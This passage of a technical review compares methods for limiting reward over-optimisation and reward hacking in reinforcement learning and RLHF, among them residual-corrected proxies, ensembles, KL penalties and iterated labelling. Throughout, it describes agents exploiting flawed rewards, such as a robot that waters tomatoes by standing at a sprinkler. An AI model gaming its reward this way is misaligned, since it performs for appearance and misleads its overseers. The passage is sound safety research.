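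These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because each figure uses the penalty strength that scored best under the true reward, which a designer normally can't measure. The penalties also depend on a good base policy. In the pandemic task, even the best version tested, which scored −10.2, closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that when the base policy is weak, a strong penalty keeps the agent close to poor behaviour and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy reward. In their tests, repairing the proxy reward worked better than penalising distance from the base policy.

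### When several reward models disagree

An ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately, can show where the reward is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

Using the lowest score fails if all the models make the same mistake. If three residuals for the dose example continue beyond 5 with slopes of −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6, the totals rise by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 per unit, so an agent maximising the lowest total still chooses a dose of 30. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean works better because the lines spread apart as the dose increases. With a multiple of 7.5, the agent stops at 10, but with a multiple below 1.5 it doesn't stop before 30.

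If the residuals levelled off instead, their disagreement would too, while the proxy kept rising. The agent would still choose 30 unless the multiple were very large. Bounded residuals like those of Cao and colleagues could have this problem with a proxy that has no upper limit. A penalty on distance would then be safer, because it doesn't depend on disagreement between the models.

For language models, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty of that kind. The penalty grows as an output's internal features move away from those of outputs the model produced before reinforcement learning, and it grows faster in directions where those outputs vary little.

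### Fresh labels

Penalties keep the agent near the training data, and labelling the agent's new outputs extends that data to cover them. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) distinguishes sampling error, which comes from having few samples, from the error caused by using a reward model trained on an earlier policy's behaviour. Collecting more outputs from the current policy should reduce the sampling error, but the second error remains until someone labels those outputs and retrains the reward model.

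In the dose example, a designer could raise the limit in steps, as Kahrs and Marquardt did with their plant. With labels up to 5, the agent is allowed doses up to 7.5. Judges then label doses up to 7.5. The reward is still rising at that dose, so the next limit is 11.25. Labels up to 11.25 show the peak at 10, and the agent settles there.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated labelling with a small language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and optimised the policy again. After one round, the gold score collapsed below zero at a KL divergence of about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at high divergence if each round restarted from the original policy. Training on the labels from all rounds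 worked best. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

When a round instead continued from the previous round's policy, a badly over-optimised policy rarely recovered, even with a better reward model. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did little better than using the latest one. Averaging and taking the lowest score both worked better with larger reward models.

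New labels help only if they cover the right behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain why the method of Cao and colleagues failed on one of their tasks, in which a robot should water all the tomatoes in a small grid. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing at a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. The robot went to the sprinkler, so the only comparisons were between slightly different routes to it. The residual learned to reward watering the tomatoes along the way, and the robot never visited the rest.

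Their own method compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, which need not be good. A randomly initialised reference worked about as well in most tests. They prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference, provided the judges compare regret and make no errors. This guarantee can be weak. In the dose example, with a reference dose of 5, any dose between 5 and 15 passes the comparison. The proxy reward is highest at the top of this range, so the agent could settle just below 15, where its true reward is barely higher than the reference's.

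### Corrected rewards against fully learned ones

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran the closest available test of whether a proxy helps. On four tasks, they compared their corrected reward with rewards learned entirely from preferences. After two updates, the corrected reward produced much better behaviour on three tasks and about the same on the fourth, the traffic task. None of the other methods significantly outperformed it at any point after labelling began.

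The fully learned rewards were also unstable. On the tomato task, after 1,800 comparisons, one of them rewarded the robot whenever it stood on a tomato's square. This rule fitted the labelled examples, in which visiting more of these squares had always been better. The robot then stayed on one square, which earned it nothing more under the true reward. The corrected reward didn't have this flaw.

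The benefit depends on the proxy containing some useful information. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the proxy with a randomly initialised network on the tomato task, their method no longer came close to the best behaviour, and they recommend learning from scratch in such cases. Cao and colleagues found that a robot arm still succeeded with a random baseline. These results don't directly conflict, because the tasks differed and Cao and colleagues' baseline was random noise of about the same size as the residual.

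In all these comparisons, new labels kept arriving as the agent's behaviour changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closer to testing extrapolation when they froze the corrected rewards and trained new agents on them for longer than before. Performance held up on the traffic task and improved on the pandemic task, but eventually deteriorated on the insulin task. They didn't run the same test on the fully learned rewards. No published study appears to have frozen both kinds of reward on the same labels and compared them outside the labelled range. The evidence therefore favours correcting a proxy over learning the whole reward when labels are scarce and keep arriving, but it doesn't show which extrapolates better.

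### Baselines that can be checked

Some rewards have a baseline much closer to a physical law. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct, and an engineer can set a limit on the force a robot may apply. Optimising against such a check does no harm if it measures what people want, but a check can have loopholes.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) combines a checker of this kind with a learned reward model. The checker separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and a bounded learned score ranks the answers within each group. If the two groups' score ranges don't overlap, errors in the learned score can't rank a wrong answer above a right one. Bounding the residual is therefore a safeguard when the checker is reliable, although it was dangerous with a negated proxy.

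The learned score alone would have been less safe. On average across groups of answers, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. The median was 92%, so it usually ranked answers well but did badly on some groups.

A fully learned reward can also stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model to estimate the probability that an answer was correct, calibrated the estimator on answers from four other models, and then froze it. A 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained against this reward for 100 steps. Throughout, the average reward was 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy did not learn to inflate its reward. This is good evidence that reward hacking isn't inevitable, but the run was short and the questions had definite answers, so the result may not extend to longer training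 or to questions without definite answers.

### Which physical findings carry over

The findings about learners should transfer with little change, because both fields use the same kinds of network as residuals. A reward residual will also extrapolate in a straight line or level off, depending on its architecture, and better inputs should help it as they helped physical residuals. For example, a traffic residual has a simpler function to learn if it receives the number of cars waiting on the ramp rather than every car's position and speed.

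Holding out every comparison that involves the latest policy tests a reward model's extrapolation, much as holding out whole batches does for a physics model. A random sample of pairs would mostly test interpolation. Average error is less useful here than in physics because a single large overestimate can determine what the agent does. A better test would check the reward model's accuracy in the situations it scores highest.

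When the residual corrects a reward, a novelty detector can still recognise unfamiliar behaviour, but it should then lower the total reward or stop the agent, not just remove the correction. A cap on the residual is useful only if the designer trusts the baseline more than the residual. Extending the data in steps also works for rewards, but it requires people who can judge the new behaviour. Judging it may be harder than measuring a reactor at a new temperature, especially if the behaviour looks good for reasons the judges don't notice.

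Self-correction in a physical system can limit a model's errors, but policy optimisation doesn't have this benefit. Drag slows a ball that falls too fast, whereas an agent that finds an action the reward overrates will repeat it. The success of the river hybrids is also a poor guide, because their networks set parameters in equations that conserve water. No such law would constrain a network that set the weights of a traffic proxy, and if the proxy measured only average speed, no weight could make it count the cars stuck on the ramp.
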